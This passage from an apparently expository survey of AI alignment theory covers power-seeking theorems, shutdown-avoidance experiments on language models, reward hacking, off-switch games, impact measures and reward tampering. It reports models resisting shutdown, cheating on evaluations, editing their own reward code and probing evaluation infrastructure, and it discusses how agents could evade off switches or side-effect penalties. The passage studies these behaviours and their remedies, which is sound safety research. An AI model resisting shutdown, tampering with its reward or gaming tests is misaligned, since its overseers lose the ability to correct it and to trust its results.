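In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a similar objection against Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Counting the rearrangements would be relevant if a slightly different design or training run could easily have given the agent one of them, but Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

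Thorstad's most original objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The same thing happens in the candy example if candy comes in three flavours, each a separate final outcome. Five different rewards can then be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways, and 72 of these give the highest reward to a kind of candy.

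If most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. The alternative is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds this more plausible, and I think most readers would too, but then we can infer little about what an agent will value from the number of states, so the objection to counting them succeeds. To restore the argument, someone would have to explain why the outcomes in the model are the ones whose values training is likely to vary independently.

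Thorstad also separates three claims: that power may help with many goals, that agents may be likely to pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, whether these are harmful or benign, such as saving whales. Thorstad reports that J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental divergence" (2025) raises a related doubt: an agent may favour keeping options open, but disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

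Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without using MDPs. His agents make choices in a finite decision tree and care about the final outcome. Their goals are random, in the sense that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that is available from the other position, and others as well. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

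Survival usually fits this definition, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got by dying. This argument doesn't count states, so Dreamland doesn't undermine it as long as a surviving agent could still go there. The argument fails if the agent cares how an outcome came about, because ignoring a shutdown order and then doing nothing is different from obeying the order. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers usually know something about their agent, and they can train it to have the aversion.

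Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The first position is better for an agent that is happy with everything except one outcome, because it gets what it wants with certainty there and with probability 5/6 in the second. The second is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, because its chance of getting it is 1/2 there and 1/3 in the first.

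The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would want it, and might take large risks to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore a useful guide to the behaviour of future AI systems if they have a good chance of gaining such power, but much less useful if they have many rivals and seeking power has significant drawbacks and rarely succeeds.

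### Evidence from language models

Shutdown experiments test behaviour more directly. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

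A Google DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown when the prompt explained how to comply. They also stopped when it gave the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the original behaviour therefore looks like an attempt to finish the task under unclear instructions. If the models' goals were drawn at random from all those that fit training, there would be no reason to expect a sentence in the prompt to have such a large effect. But Grok 4's 72% shows that an instruction to comply isn't always enough.

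Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, examined how such tendencies change during training. They tested an open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in the process. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

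| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check. Most of the initial rise came before that stage, and the further rise to 46.1% is small compared with the uncertainty. The later fall is clearer. Compared with the version trained only on example answers, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make such answers more common. This may be because a checker for maths or code gives a model little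 direct incentive to acquire resources or resist shutdown.

The percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak and 88% at the end. The test also measures the model's written answers rather than its goals. Alparslan and colleagues note that a fall in answers about strategically appearing aligned could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or only that it writes such reasoning down less often.

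## When the specified reward is not what the designer wants

The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the designer specifies. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. Suppose the designer of the candy example makes a single mistake and gives chocolate a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5. At γ = 0.9, chocolate is then worth 9 under the proxy and the hug only 8, so the optimal policy waits and then takes the chocolate, the worst of the three final outcomes by the true reward. This policy has a true value of 4.23 from the start, compared with 6.66 for the hug and 6.3 for the candy.

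### Which proxies are safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as cleaning a room is all-or-nothing. The proxy sometimes gives one plan a higher value than another when the owner values them equally, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, and the owner ranks them the other way.

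The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in any finite MDP, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

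A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state-action pair, with the rewards as weights. Starting from a policy that gives every action some chance, small changes can shift the visits in any direction the environment allows. Unless the values under the proxy reward and the designer's intended reward increase in exactly the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small shifts are still possible.

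Skalse and colleagues prove that a nontrivial unhackable proxy exists for every finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly: the result fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

This definition is very strict. Suppose the designer's only error is to give candy a reward of 0.71 instead of 0.7. The optimal policy is still to wait for the hug. But a policy that waits and then picks the hug 87% of the time, and chocolate otherwise, is worth 6.34 under both reward functions, while candy is worth 6.30 under the true reward and 6.39 under the proxy. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition counts harmless disagreements,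 such as a dishwashing robot's failure to discover a policy that solves climate change.

### Proxies that work until the agent optimizes them

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a proxy reward. The designer picks a proxy that tracks the true reward under that behaviour, so the definition requires the two rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

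In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Cars optimized for the proxy block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely but the cars on the ramps never get anywhere.

If the base policy in the candy example always takes the candy, it never reaches chocolate, so the mistaken 0.9 doesn't affect the correlation, which is perfect. Optimizing the proxy then lowers the true value from 6.3 to 4.23, which counts as hacking. The 0.71 error doesn't count as hacking, because the optimized policy still gets the hug.

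The remedy is to penalize the agent for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The agent maximizes

proxy value − λ × √χ²

where χ² is the average, over the new policy's visits, of how many times more often it makes each visit than the base policy does, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. If the proxy's gain outweighs the penalty, with λ set from the correlation, the true reward must have gone up too. Language-model training usually applies a different penalty, the KL divergence, to the model's choice of actions. KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it does less to discourage very unusual behaviour.

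They trained policies in several simulations. In the glucose task, an insulin controller's proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. In the chatbot task, a larger preference model stands in for the true reward. Higher numbers are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
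| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

The KL penalty fails in the glucose task because giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only a little but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. However, the table shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer can't measure. The guarantee also covers only policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy always takes the candy, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that sometimes takes the chocolate or the hug.

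*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy reward itself. It proves that the optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but not under the stricter definition.

Deployed models cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. Among models tested in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found attempted cheating in every model it tested on hacking tasks, with no clear trend as models became more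 capable. AISI infers that the details of training matter a lot. Neither set of tests shows whether a flaw in the training reward caused the cheating.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach is for the agent to treat the reward it was given as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She designs the reward function for dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. The function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

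Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one. The robot assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy that works well in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the proxy's behaviour earns in training)

A higher β means the robot assumes the designer is more skilled. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since there was no lava in training, a true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns how she values grass but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

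A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still take risks. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take four steps across one square of lava or eight steps around it. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the short route has an expected reward of −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The short route then scores −14, and the robot takes the detour.

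In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that was trained on the three familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't recover a true reward that isn't among the candidates the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

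### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the robot can keep learning what the human wants while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of two cooks who each receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human has in mind. The game's solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. One can find it by converting the game into a partially observable MDP in which the human's goal is the hidden part of the state.

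*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is, allows the action when it would help, and switches the robot off when it would do harm, deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

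Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains by waiting only if the human's choice depends on what the action is worth, so it never gains if the switch is pressed at random.

If the human errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This is better than acting only if e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. This rule is sensible for a self-driving car with a toddler on board, but it also means the robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

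Designers can't fix this just by making the robot less certain, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the only source of new information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxes these assumptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI have different information, and the AI may do better by not deferring even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, suppose an action is initially equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the AI has private evidence that makes it 90% likely to be good. The human follows separate evidence that is right 80% of the time. Acting has an expected value of 8 and deferring 7, so the AI acts without deferring. The paper also shows that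 giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many states, and in each one the AI can act or ask. The AI defers when it has learned that asking brings more reward, so it needs no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. This is closer to how developers train current systems, but it makes the AI's willingness to ask depend on rewards that someone has to specify correctly.

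### Penalizing side effects

Impact measures don't try to work out what the designer left out. They penalize the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be in some baseline:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s))

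In a deterministic world, reach(x, s) is γ^n if the shortest path from x to s takes n steps, and 0 if there is no path.

Suppose the agent in the candy example can also stay at the start, and staying is the baseline. Moving to candy makes the other four states unreachable, so at γ = 0.9 the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81)/5 = 0.70. Moving to wait makes only the start and candy unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.38.

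Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ for each of them. It then receives

R(s, a) − (λ/scale) × sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 per step at the hug, Q is 7.29 for staying at the start, 8.1 for moving to wait and 0 for taking the candy. After scaling, the penalty is 1.00λ for taking the candy and 0.11λ for waiting.

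AUP penalizes waiting because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't discourage an agent from acquiring new options. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch keeps more states within reach than doing nothing would, so relative reachability doesn't penalize it, but AUP does if the auxiliary goals are easier to achieve when the agent keeps running. This makes AUP a more direct response to the worry about POWER.

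In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated grids based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily destroy patterns of living cells while working on its task. Using just one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the AUP agent completed its task and avoided many of these side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

The effect of penalizing an agent's side effects depends on the baseline used to measure them. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may stop other people from making irreversible changes, such as eating a meal. If it is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that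 moment avoids both problems, but it can miss harm that builds up after the agent has set something in motion. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that because these measures track what the agent itself can do, it could also evade them by building a second, more powerful machine while keeping its own abilities about the same.

### When the agent can change its reward

So far, the agent has exploited a badly chosen reward function without altering it. In reward tampering, the agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes it or the information that process receives. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a 2025 taxonomy of reward hacking, separates reward tampering from wireheading, in which an agent modifies its own reward processing. Many writers, however, use the two terms interchangeably.

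Tampering breaks the convention that the agent can't interfere with how its reward is computed. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues modelled this with a corrupt reward MDP, in which each state has a true reward and an observed reward that may be corrupted. Skalse and colleagues point out that these correspond exactly to the true and proxy rewards in reward hacking, so tampering can count as a special case of it. A reward function could penalize tampering if the state records the effects.

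Everitt and colleagues proposed a more general repair in 2021. Let θ be the contents of the file that defines the reward. A standard agent scores each future state with the file's contents at that time, R(s; θ_future), while the repaired agent scores them all with the file's current contents, R(s; θ_now).

Suppose the agent in the candy example can spend a step at the start rewriting the file so that every state gives a reward of 1. For a standard agent at γ = 0.9, this is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 6.66 it gets by going for the hug. For the repaired agent, rewriting the file only wastes a step and is worth at most 0.9 × 6.66 = 5.99, so it leaves the file unchanged.

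But by the same reasoning, the repaired agent may try to stop the designer from correcting the file, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its future self will always follow the current file, even if the file changes. Such an agent has no reason to protect the file, but its plans can go wrong when the file does change. Neither design prevents the agent from tampering with its information, such as by putting a picture of a clean room in front of its camera. To prevent this, they suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the room instead of on the camera image, which works only if designers can identify those beliefs.

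Language models have tampered with their rewards in experiments, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that the conditions were constructed. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first in easily discovered ways, such as agreeing with a user's political views, and then in more sophisticated ones. In a final test it had not trained on, the model edited its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. AISI describes a less artificial case from its hacking evaluations. A setup error had made a task impossible, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

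### When the agent is part of the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make a broader objection in their 2019 essay "Embedded Agency". An MDP separates the agent from its environment, but a real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment and is smaller than it. Modellers can partly fix this by adding particular events to the state, such as shutdown or a rewritten reward file, but they have to think of each one in advance.

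The difference in size is harder to repair. A world described by n bits has 2^n possible states, so an agent embedded in that world can't store a table with one value for each state and has to plan with a simplified model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that errors in such a model cause much the same trouble as errors in the reward. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Over all policies, including those that change with time, any two models are exploitable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equally good. So even with a perfect reward function, a policy that looks better in the model may not be better in the world. As a partial repair, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid ranking reversals above a chosen size.

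When an agent is part of the world, it is also unclear what its options are. An MDP specifies what would happen after every action, including those the agent never takes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows its own source code and must choose between $5 and $10. If it could prove that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would be true in formal logic, because the "if" part is false. The agent might then take the $5 because of that statement, which would make the proof correct.

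Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a partial fix. The algorithm assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, so an agent can be uncertain about the result of its own computation. It doesn't settle what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.
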